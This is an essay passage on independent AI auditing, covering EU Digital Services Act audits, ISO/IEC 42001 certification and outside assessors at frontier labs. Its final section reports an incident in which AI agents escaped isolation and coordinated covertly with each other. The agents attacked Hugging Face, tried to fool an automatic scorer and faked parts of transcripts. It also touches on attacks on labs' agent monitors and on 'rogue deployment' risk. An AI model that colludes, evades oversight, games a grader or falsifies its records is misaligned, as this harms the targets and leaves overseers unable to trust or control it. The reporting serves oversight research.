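Wright and colleagues also suggest a minimum impact ratio. This would give the audits consequences, but it would also encourage results that barely pass, like the pollution readings in Gujarat. If New York banned tools with ratios under 0.8, employers would have a much stronger reason to look for auditors who could produce a ratio of 0.81, so the city would need to accredit and check auditors before imposing the ban.

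## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The first reports, published in late 2024, cover some of the most widely used AI systems, including the recommender systems that choose which posts and videos people see and the software that moderates content. As in New York, the audited companies choose and pay their auditors. But the European Commission publishes a list of the services that must be audited, so anyone can see when an audit is missing. Auditors have reported many breaches of detailed procedural duties but have been much more reluctant to judge how well platforms handle serious risks, especially where the Commission was already investigating.

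The audits will soon cover OpenAI, a frontier AI company. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. The Act's duties for such services begin four months after designation, and the first audit report is due within a year of that, so OpenAI's should be ready by about December 2027.

### The rules for platforms and auditors

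The Commission can designate any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A designated service must assess its "systemic risks" every year and take effective measures against them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and effects on elections. An auditor then checks whether the service complied with these duties and many smaller ones.

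Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, contains three specific rules on independence:

- The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12.
- It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) specifies that the services auditors are forbidden to provide to the platform include training, software consulting and help with checking its own compliance. However, a firm that audits the platform's accounts can also do the Digital Services Act audit. The platform must verify that its auditor qualifies. Neither the regulation nor the Act requires auditors to be accredited.

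These rules are stricter than New York's, but an auditor can still lose a lot of money if a client leaves. A firm that earns €2 million a year from an audit would earn €20 million by keeping the client for the full ten years.

Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. Their conclusion on the platform's compliance with each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40.

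The regulation always requires auditors to analyze evidence about how algorithmic systems comply, but they have to test the systems only if they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary. The regulation's introductory text suggests reproducing the platform's accuracy figures, running simulations and trying to defeat its safeguards. It also mentions chat features based on large language models.

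A platform whose audit report is not fully positive has a month to set out how it will respond. It can reject the auditor's recommendations if it gives reasons.

### What the auditors concluded

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The consulting firm FTI audited X.

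KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest comparison of the results, though KPMG audits platforms itself and so has some interest in showing that the system works. In the first round, 84% of overall opinions were negative. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, by KPMG authors, counts 18 of 19 reports as negative, probably because it includes two platforms that received no overall opinion. In the second round, published in late 2025, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no opinion. Two other services, Temu and XNXX, had not published a report by December 2025.

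So auditors who depend on their clients do report failures, which auditors under Gujarat's old system rarely did. But the results for individual duties in the second round show that the failures were concentrated in certain areas:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly telling people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
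| Disclosing the main parameters of recommender systems | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Keeping minors safe | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reducing those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

An auditor can check whether notices went out on time by sampling them, but must use judgment to decide whether a platform has done enough about election disinformation. Auditors rarely found that platforms had fallen short on questions that required such judgment. This pattern fits the inequality from the Gujarat section, because a false pass is easier to expose when the facts are easy to check. Another possible explanation is that platforms find it harder to send millions of notices on time than to write an acceptable risk assessment.

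Across all duties, the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6% and the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG calls this a steady improvement, but the percentages leave out every duty on which the auditor gave no conclusion. If an auditor passes a platform on eight duties and fails it on two, then declines to judge those two the following year, the platform's share of positive conclusions rises from 80% to 100% even though its compliance has not changed.

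Comparisons between platforms are also unreliable. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative conclusion in the first round, but had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. Its auditor gave one opinion for each article of the Act, and KPMG counted that opinion once for every duty in the article, which may have exaggerated the change.

### What the auditors declined to judge

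In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk and the protection of minors. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that the auditors said they didn't have enough evidence to form an opinion, because the Commission was investigating these matters and might have contrary evidence they hadn't seen. This followed guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. Albert thinks the unstated reason is fear of liability if the Commission later contradicts the auditor.

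The Act lets auditors leave gaps if they explain them. But the argument for these gaps is weak, because an auditor only needs a high level of confidence based on the evidence it can get, and EY reported that Facebook's owner, Meta, had cooperated fully. Holznagel argues that an investigation should give auditors the kind of reasonable doubt that requires them to run tests, but the auditors treated it as a reason to stop.

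The auditors were also cautious about algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY said it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn. EY did inspect the code of YouTube's recommender system and confirm that its main parameters matched what YouTube had told the public. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the system pushes harmful videos to teenagers. The good results for recommender systems in the table are also about disclosure.

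Where auditors did assess systemic risk, they mostly checked procedures. For example, the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search each recommended a clearer policy on when to assess a new feature before launch, which the Act requires if the feature is likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. According to Albert, the auditors didn't say whether the platforms should have assessed any particular feature.

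### X replaces a critical auditor

FTI didn't follow the industry guidance. It judged whether X had met its duties on systemic risk even though the Commission was investigating the matter, and was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on those duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of data-related risks but never produced it.

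X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the law was uncertain and that the Commission might reach a different view. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. In the second round, X received no negative conclusions, according to KPMG.

X's change of auditor looks like auditor shopping, though X may have had other reasons and the Act doesn't require platforms to keep their auditors. Of the 19 platforms in both rounds, only X and AliExpress switched. Most of the others also received negative overall opinions but kept their auditors, so platforms don't seem to drop an auditor for finding a few failures on procedural duties. AliExpress's switch is harder to interpret, because KPMG had declined to judge whether it met its main duties on systemic risk.

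At least one platform has kept a critical auditor. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that Pornhub refuses to verify ages across its whole site and that FTI has rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for two years running. Their article draws on the third round of reports, which are still being published. One platform left its auditor after harsh findings and another stayed, so it is too early to say how often auditors lose clients by criticising them.

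### Auditors' conclusions and the Commission's findings

One way to judge the auditors would be to check whether they find the same problems as the Commission. The table lists their conclusions on systemic risk beside the Commission's later actions, some of which concern other duties.

| Platform | Auditor's conclusion on systemic risk | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | KPMG: none on the main duties in round one | €550 million fine over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products |
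| Facebook and Instagram | EY: none on the main duties in round one | Preliminary finding on scam advertisements, December 2026 |
| TikTok | KPMG: none on the main duties in round one | Preliminary finding of a breach, November 2026 |
| X | FTI: partly negative in round one; BDO: none where the Commission was investigating in round two | €120 million fine on transparency duties, December 2025; systemic risk was still under investigation |

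The European Commission (2026) announced the TikTok finding in a social media post. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is joining the effort to overturn X's fine. Preliminary findings can change after the company replies.

The Meta case gives the best idea of what auditors might have found. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta didn't properly assess the tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures, or do enough to detect accounts created to post scam advertisements in bulk. The Commission says Meta had identified the risk, but that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual risk assessments. An auditor with access to Meta's data and staff should have been able to notice at least some of this.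 The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024 and announced these findings 32 months later. If auditors stay silent for that long, the public learns less about the duties that are most likely to have been breached than about the others.

Auditors mostly gave no verdict in the cases in the table, so it doesn't show that they wrongly passed these platforms. A fairer test would take the duties that auditors approved before the Commission opened a case and count how often it later found a breach. None of the published comparisons described here does this. In at least one case, an auditor may have missed a problem that outsiders had noticed. Platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram didn't remember when users had chosen it. Holznagel found no mention of this problem in EY's audits.

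### Vague duties or dependent auditors

The auditors' main defense is that the law is too vague. KPMG attributes the large number of comments on systemic risk to the broad and subjective wording of the duties, and says that platforms and auditors need more guidance. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not interpret the law, and Meta would define ambiguous terms. Meta decided, for instance, that answering a complaint about Facebook "without undue delay" means within 72 hours.

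This approach can reward low standards. A platform that allows itself 72 hours to answer and takes 70 meets its benchmark, while one that promises an answer in 24 hours and takes 30 misses its own, despite being more than twice as fast.

Holznagel argues that auditors must judge compliance with the Act rather than with the platform's reading of it, and that disagreements between auditors would help clarify the law. But the Commission's own rules require auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor doubts the benchmark, the auditor should give a "positive with comments" opinion, not a "negative" one. Auditors who defer to a platform's reading of the Act therefore have a better excuse than Holznagel allows, and the Commission is partly to blame.

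Still, FTI worked under the same rules and reached conclusions. For example, it ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms were written in plain language, and it disclosed the standard it used. X's compliance may also have been worse, which would have made it easier to fault.

Critics such as Albert worry that the platforms have captured their auditors. Commercial dependence alone can't explain why FTI and the large accounting firms behaved differently, since FTI's client was paying it too. The industry's shared guidance is a better explanation. But dependence may decide which approach survives, if platforms can replace an auditor like FTI with one that follows the guidance. Declining to judge is also very safe for an auditor, because it avoids upsetting the client and nobody can later prove it wrong, as they could with a false pass. The Act allows the Commission to fine auditors for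 giving it misleading information, but the article on fines doesn't mention careless audits.

Clearer standards seem to help. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, and most companies now compare their safeguards with them, according to Scott and Jahangir. Similar guidelines on recommender systems would give auditors a firmer standard to test against than the platform's own definitions.

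The Act already allows the Commission to appoint its own auditors to help monitor platforms, so the Commission could have them repeat parts of a random sample of audits, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. The annual supervisory fee that platforms already pay the Commission could also fund auditors whom the Commission assigns to platforms, though that would probably require a change to Article 37.

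The easiest step would be for the Commission to tell auditors that an investigation is not a reason to withhold a conclusion. As of December 2025, it had not formally addressed the issue. It would be worth doing so before ChatGPT's first audit. Otherwise, if the Commission starts investigating how OpenAI handles ChatGPT's risks, an auditor that follows the industry's guidance could decline to judge the same question.

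## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: what they certify and who accredits the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the first international standard for how an organization manages its AI. A company that follows the standard can pay a certifier to audit it and then show the certificate to customers. Certification is voluntary. The public learns less from it than from the platform audits under the Digital Services Act, because the certifier must keep the audit report confidential unless the client publishes it.

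Like other management-system certificates, a 42001 certificate covers the company's processes, not the quality of any particular model. Experience with older certificates suggests its value will depend on how strict the certifiers are and whether customers look beyond the certificate.

### What an AI management system is

ISO/IEC (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected policies, objectives and processes an organization uses when providing, developing or using AI. For the developer of the hiring tool from earlier sections, this might mean a written AI policy, a manager responsible for addressing bias, a list of risks, a procedure for testing each update and a log of complaints.

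ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), it follows a cycle of planning, acting, checking and correcting mistakes, and has an annex of 38 controls grouped under nine objectives. The organization must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, the system's impact on them. It then lists the controls it has chosen in a statement of applicability. The standard sets no maximum for bias or error rates, so the organization must set its own.

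### Choosing the scope

Companies choose which of their activities to have certified, and their choices vary widely. The cloud provider AWS announced a certificate in November 2024 that covered four named services, although it sells many other AI services. The certificate held by Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, covers its use of AI in software development, consulting and internal work. ACM Cert's *Certificato N. IT26-08316* (2026), held by the Italian consulting firm EY Advisory, is much broader and covers AI systems from design to monitoring and improvement.

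The certifier has to check that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, so the hiring tool's developer can't certify its complaint handling and leave out its bias testing. But if the developer sells three products, it could limit the scope to the one with the best records. An employer who reads "ISO 42001 certified" on the developer's website won't know which product the certificate covers. The employer can ask the certifier, which normally has to disclose a certificate's scope on request.

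### The audit and the visits that follow

Most of the rules for certifiers appear in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a form that India's accreditation body uses to check them. The rules set a three-year cycle:

| Step | Timing | What the auditors do |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Before certification | Read the documents, learn how the system is designed and judge whether the company is ready for stage 2 |
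| Stage 2 | After stage 1 | Check that the company has put the system into practice and follows its own policies and procedures |
| Surveillance | At least once a calendar year, starting within 12 months | Check complaints, changes, internal audits and earlier problems, often without repeating the full audit |
| Recertification | In the third year, before the certificate expires | Review the whole system again |

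Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read a sample of the records. If they find a major failure to meet the standard, the company has to fix it and the certifier has to verify the fix before issuing a certificate. For a minor failure, the company only needs an acceptable plan to fix it. Someone who did not carry out the audit decides whether to grant the certificate.

The certifier agrees the audit dates with the company in advance. It can make short-notice or unannounced visits to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up on suspended clients, but these visits aren't routine. A dishonest company would usually have advance warning, as PIP did before TÜV Rheinland's visits.

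A company can also tell the certifier that some information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to share. The certifier must then decide whether it can do an adequate audit without that information and, if not, refuse to start until it gets access. A strict certifier and a lenient one could easily decide differently, and the certificate doesn't have to mention what the auditors couldn't see.

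### How a certified company can sell a bad model

Suppose the developer's procedure requires a bias test for every update of the hiring tool. In March, a test shows that the tool recommends 40 of every 100 qualified men but only 24 of every 100 qualified women, an impact ratio of 0.60. The developer records the result, assigns an engineer to fix the problem and sets a deadline of September. A manager approves continued sales in the meantime, as the procedure allows. When the auditor visits in May, the records are complete and the developer has followed its procedure. The developer could well keep its certificate while the tool disadvantages women for another four months.

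The auditor might still object, because the audit also has to determine whether the management system is effective and has achieved its objectives. The developer would have missed an objective of keeping the ratio at 0.90 or above, but met an objective of testing every update. A company that sets modest objectives may find it easier to keep its certificate than an ambitious one. The same problem arises with platforms' own benchmarks under the Digital Services Act. An auditor can limit this by questioning objectives that ignore a risk the company has identified.

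The certificate still has some value here, since a developer without a management system might never have run the test. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is right that it does not attest that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The rules for certifiers reflect this limit by requiring a 42001 certificate to state that it doesn't authorize the labeling of products, and by barring the company from putting the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging.

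Following ISO/IEC 42001 also doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act. European standards bodies are drafting separate standards for that purpose, although ISMS.online, which sells help with certification, calls ISO/IEC 42001 the "leading candidate" for a harmonized standard. Some of the European standards adopt ISO/IEC texts with changes, so a certified company may already have done much of the work needed to meet them.

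A more specific certificate would give customers more information, but it would go out of date sooner. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit draws this lesson from cybersecurity, where more detailed certification may be valid for a shorter time. ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can last three years partly because they don't describe any particular version of a model.

### Extra rules for the certifiers

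ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, already bans them from selling advice on such systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds to that standard and also bars certifiers from advising their 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. Certifiers can't carry out a client's internal audits either, even under another name.

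This removes a conflict that some New York auditors had, but the certifier still has an interest in keeping the client that chooses and pays it. Suppose a certifier earns €10,000 a year from a company's AI certificate and €40,000 from the company's certificates for quality, security and environmental management. Refusing the AI certificate could put all €50,000 a year at risk. The standard does not offset this with anything like Gujarat's random assignment of auditors or back-checks.

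Each auditor needs at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year's with AI, and 24 hours of audit training. One year of AI experience may be enough to check whether a developer ran its bias tests, but probably not to judge whether the tests were any good. The lead auditor normally needs experience of three 42001 audits. During a transition period that can last until 2027, three information security audits count instead, presumably because so few people had audited an AI management system when the standard came out.

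Certifiers must also have insurance or an equivalent, with cover proportionate to their clients' turnover. The cover is for breaches of the certification requirements, not product liability, so a job applicant whom the hiring tool unfairly rejected probably couldn't rely on it.

### What an accreditor checks

On India's accreditation form, for example, the certifier lists which of its documents covers each clause of the two standards, and the accreditor's assessors mark whether the certifier complies and add comments. Accreditors normally also observe some audits to check how the certifier works. The accreditor therefore examines the certifier's procedures and the certifier examines the developer's, but neither has to test the model.

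Accreditation for 42001 is also very new. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that the Standards Council of Canada had accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory. Britain's accreditor, UKAS, started with a pilot and had 12 more organizations applying in a second group. In November 2025, BSI, the British standards and certification company, became the first certifier with UKAS accreditation for 42001; it already had Dutch accreditation (BSI, 2025). By September 2026, the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand had accredited four certifiers, according to *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026).

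### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

A certifier can sell 42001 certificates without accreditation. It might follow all the rules described above, but no accreditor checks that it does, so it could write a client's policies and then certify them. BSI warns of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited providers, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

ISO doesn't keep an official count of 42001 certificates, according to the training company NovelVista. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) summarizes ISO's survey for that year, which lists almost 1.5 million certificates for ISO 9001 and about 97,000 for ISO/IEC 27001 but leaves out 42001. The remaining figures come from companies that sell certification or related services. They include figures in *Cyber security e AI* (2026), a presentation by Savini, a manager at the certifier DNV.

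| Source | Date | Count | Accredited or not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISMS.online | Early 2026 | Fewer than 500 certified organizations | Not separated |
| NovelVista | Mid-2026 | About 350 certified organizations | Not separated |
| Savini | June 23, 2026 | 46 certificates from DNV alone | Not separated |

The best available estimate is therefore a few hundred certificates in total, with no reliable figure for either the accredited or the unaccredited ones.

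IAF CertSearch, a global register, lists only accredited certificates, so an entry there is good evidence that a certificate is accredited. A missing entry is only weak evidence that it isn't, because not all certifiers report to the register. Germany's accreditor, DAkkS, doesn't require its certifiers to use the register and warns that doing so may even break accreditation law (*No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*). A buyer who can't find a certificate there should ask which body accredited the certifier and check with that body.

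### When the wrong companies want the certificate

Some of the demand for certificates comes from large customers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework* cites changes to Microsoft's supplier program and new AI rules as causes of demand. A supplier that needs a certificate to keep a customer like Microsoft will want one whether or not it cares about managing its AI well.

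The best-known evidence on who seeks such marks comes from online privacy seals. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that had a seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that did not, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among the others.

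Edelman attributes the gap between TRUSTe-certified and uncertified sites to adverse selection. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's lax checks didn't keep them out. Sites certified by BBBOnline, a stricter competitor, were slightly more trustworthy than uncertified ones. The gap doesn't show that TRUSTe's seal made websites worse. Commercial sites have more reason to buy a seal and more opportunities to misbehave, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites. SiteAdvisor also measured things that a privacy seal didn't promise.

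The same logic applies to ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose certification would cost a careful AI developer $40,000, because it already tests its models and keeps records, and a careless one $250,000, because it would have to build those processes. If the certificate brings the careful developer $100,000 in sales and the careless one $200,000, because it has a bad reputation to repair, only the careful one will apply. But if a lenient certifier accepts template documents and the careless developer can get certified for $50,000, it will gain more from the certificate than the careful one. Strict certifiers are therefore needed to deter careless developers from applying, as well as to catch developers' mistakes.

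Certifiers sometimes don't do the checks they promise. The US Federal Trade Commission found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual checks between 2006 and 2013 (*TRUSTe Settles FTC Charges it Deceived Consumers Through Its Privacy Seal Program*, 2014). TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, less than $200 for each missed check.

In a more recent case, from financial auditing, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described failures in audits and reviews behind more than 1,500 company filings (*SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers and Its Owner with Massive Fraud*, 2024). Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from auditing companies for SEC filings. Copying is a particular danger in management system audits because much of the evidence is documents that look similar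 from year to year. An accreditor could look for it by comparing a certifier's files across clients and years.

### Real improvement or adoption for show

Studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001, the environmental standard, give a more encouraging picture than the TRUSTe study, though not a uniform one.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared ISO 9001 adopters with similar non-adopters in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. The adopters were more likely to survive, and those that did had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Neither study randomly assigned companies to adopt a standard, so better management could explain part of the results.

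The newest evidence is weaker. PR Newswire's *New global research highlights significant environmental benefit of ISO 14001* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 83 countries from 1999 to 2022, led by the Standards Council of Canada. In the study, a 1% increase in ISO 14001 certificates was associated with 0.14% lower greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP. But countries that gain certificates may also be moving from heavy industry to services, which would lower emissions anyway. ISO publicized the result on the day it launched a new edition of the standard.

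*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) examined daily practice at nine certified organizations and found that much of the adoption was ceremonial. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) found that how seriously ISO 9000-certified companies in China followed the standard in their daily work depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them and whether the companies expected penalties.

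These findings are compatible, since a standard can help on average even if many companies adopt it for show. Christmann and Taylor's result is the most useful for AI because it suggests something customers can do. An employer gives the developer a reason to follow its own procedures by asking for the hiring tool's latest bias results, but not by asking only whether the developer has a certificate.

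It is too early to say which pattern 42001 will follow. *LAAF* (2026) notes that evidence on adoption is still thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025.

### Competing credentials for auditors

Individual auditors can also get certificates, and the organizations that issue them compete for customers. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, point to programs from the International Association of Privacy Professionals and the International Algorithmic Auditors Association. They worry that more programs will follow and that competing providers will lower the quality of training to make it cheaper and faster. A course with a 95% pass rate will attract more students than one with a 60% pass rate, unless employers know the difference.

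Accreditation is also beginning to reach bodies that certify individuals. TRECCERT, which certifies professionals in 42001, says it was the first organization to have this work accredited by the American accreditor ANAB. In Italy, Accredia's *Circolare informativa DC N° 21/2026* (2026) sets out how it will accredit bodies that certify AI professionals against a national standard published in April 2026.

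Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. This would limit the race to the bottom while still letting programs compete above the minimum. Their other suggestion, that governments could at least require assessments without specifying the content, is less convincing. New York specified some of the content of its audits, and auditors could still choose favorable data.

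### Britain's choice between quality and red tape

Of the three options in its 2025 roadmap, the UK government chose to start with professional certification or registration for individuals. It left for later the certification of particular processes, such as bias audits, and the accreditation of assurance firms.

The government argued against certifying processes partly because of the cost and delay. It also warned that a certificate could lead people to believe there was agreement on best practice when there was none, and could make it harder for firms to improve their methods. Although it thought accreditation was premature in general, it said that accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible way to raise quality among assurance firms in the near term.

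The UK government set up a consortium in June 2026. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the founding members, including BCS itself (the professional body for computing), UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization. The consortium has an initial term of one year to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurance providers need. A certification scheme for individuals could follow, and techUK expects it to begin with AI auditors.

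techUK's *One year on* (2026), the program for a conference in September, describes work on all three tasks as still under way. It also reports the launch of a Centre for AI Measurement, which could help supply the agreed measures that AI assessors lack. But the sector still had no agreed framework of skills and no professional body to uphold standards.

Law firm Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* interprets the phased approach as an attempt to improve quality gradually without too much red tape. By that standard, the approach is reasonable. Starting with people costs small firms little, and the skills framework will be useful under any later scheme. Compulsory accreditation in 2025 would have made firms pay for checks against standards that mostly didn't exist.

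For now, though, the policy does little about incentives. A qualified auditor still works for a firm that wants the client to come back. A professional register could change this if auditors could be removed from it. An auditor who earns £70,000 a year and could lose her career over a false report has a strong reason to refuse to sign it. A voluntary code of ethics carries no such threat, so the government should treat it as a step towards a register rather than a substitute for one.

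Accreditation is already available for 42001 certifiers. When a company offers a 42001 certificate in a bid for public work, the government could accept it only if an accredited certifier issued it. This would cost nothing to companies that don't offer a certificate, and it would make unaccredited certificates less valuable.

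## Outside assessors at frontier AI companies: access, funding and proposed audit standards

An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier checks a company's processes and doesn't have to test its AI models. A few outside groups do test models at frontier AI companies, and some have recently worked on the companies' premises. Most of this work is voluntary, so the developer decides whom to invite, what they can see and how long they can stay, and it often has some control over what they publish.

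### Who gets in, and on what terms

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Private assessors include METR, a non-profit that studies whether AI models could cause catastrophes, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed each other's systems.

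Most assessors have little more access than a paying customer. As of December 2025, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, they could usually only send prompts to a model and read its answers. A typical assessment was done once, under a confidential contract, and companies often updated their systems without having them reassessed.

In 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed sections of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. METR staff also spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and another three weeks attacking OpenAI's, and found new weaknesses in both.

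For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without any human's knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR thinks repeating such company-wide assessments is more promising than examining each model when it goes on sale.

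The terms have varied from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What METR could see | The company's control over the report |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model's reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a checklist | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve it |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models at four companies, their reasoning, and information about how staff use them | Each company could keep its non-public evidence out, but had no editorial control |
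| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to each other, but not the main model | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |

OpenAI's right to approve the GPT-5 report came closest to a veto. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and noted that it applied to no other report on its website. Lucas Sato of METR said that OpenAI's redactions had not affected the conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a document that wasn't meant as formal oversight. Readers can't check whether the redactions mattered, because they can't see what OpenAI removed. The checklist had a similar weakness because it relied on OpenAI's own word, although METR's *Progress Report* (2025) explains that the answers increased METR's confidence in its test results.

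The Frontier Risk Report had better terms. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version, but they couldn't change the report's conclusions.

METR funds its work mainly through donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, and its policy is to take no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models.

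Refusing fees removes one reason to be lenient, but METR still depends on developers for access, because it can't study unreleased models unless they invite it. In the inequality from the Gujarat section, G is an assessor's future gain from a false pass, so for METR, G includes continued access.

### Investigating OpenAI's agents after an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden "flag". Some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the store to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform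 for sharing AI models.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices. They reached an agreement with the company on July 29 and started that evening. The plan was to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, for a total of six days.

The extra visits made a large difference. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it provided 1,196, some of them repeats, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators learned only then that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was an agent's name.

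The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI had asked for one of the seven, on whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behavior. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, and they had to ask for data because they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

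Within those limits, METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An earlier news report, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, had described the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. METR also found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale.

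METR wrote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stood by its conclusions and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them beyond what the report noted.

Readers disagreed about the investigation's value. In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another thought it was much better than having only OpenAI's account. Both seem right. The investigation is good evidence about what the agents did between July 7 and 13, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

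### Three scales of independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue in their 2026 protocol that auditors of AI agents can't simply be "independent" or "not independent". They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales, and the lowest score is the overall grade. Applying the scales to METR's investigation takes some judgment, but the scores would be roughly as follows:

| Scale | Grade 0 | Grade 3 | METR's investigation |
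|---|---|---|---|
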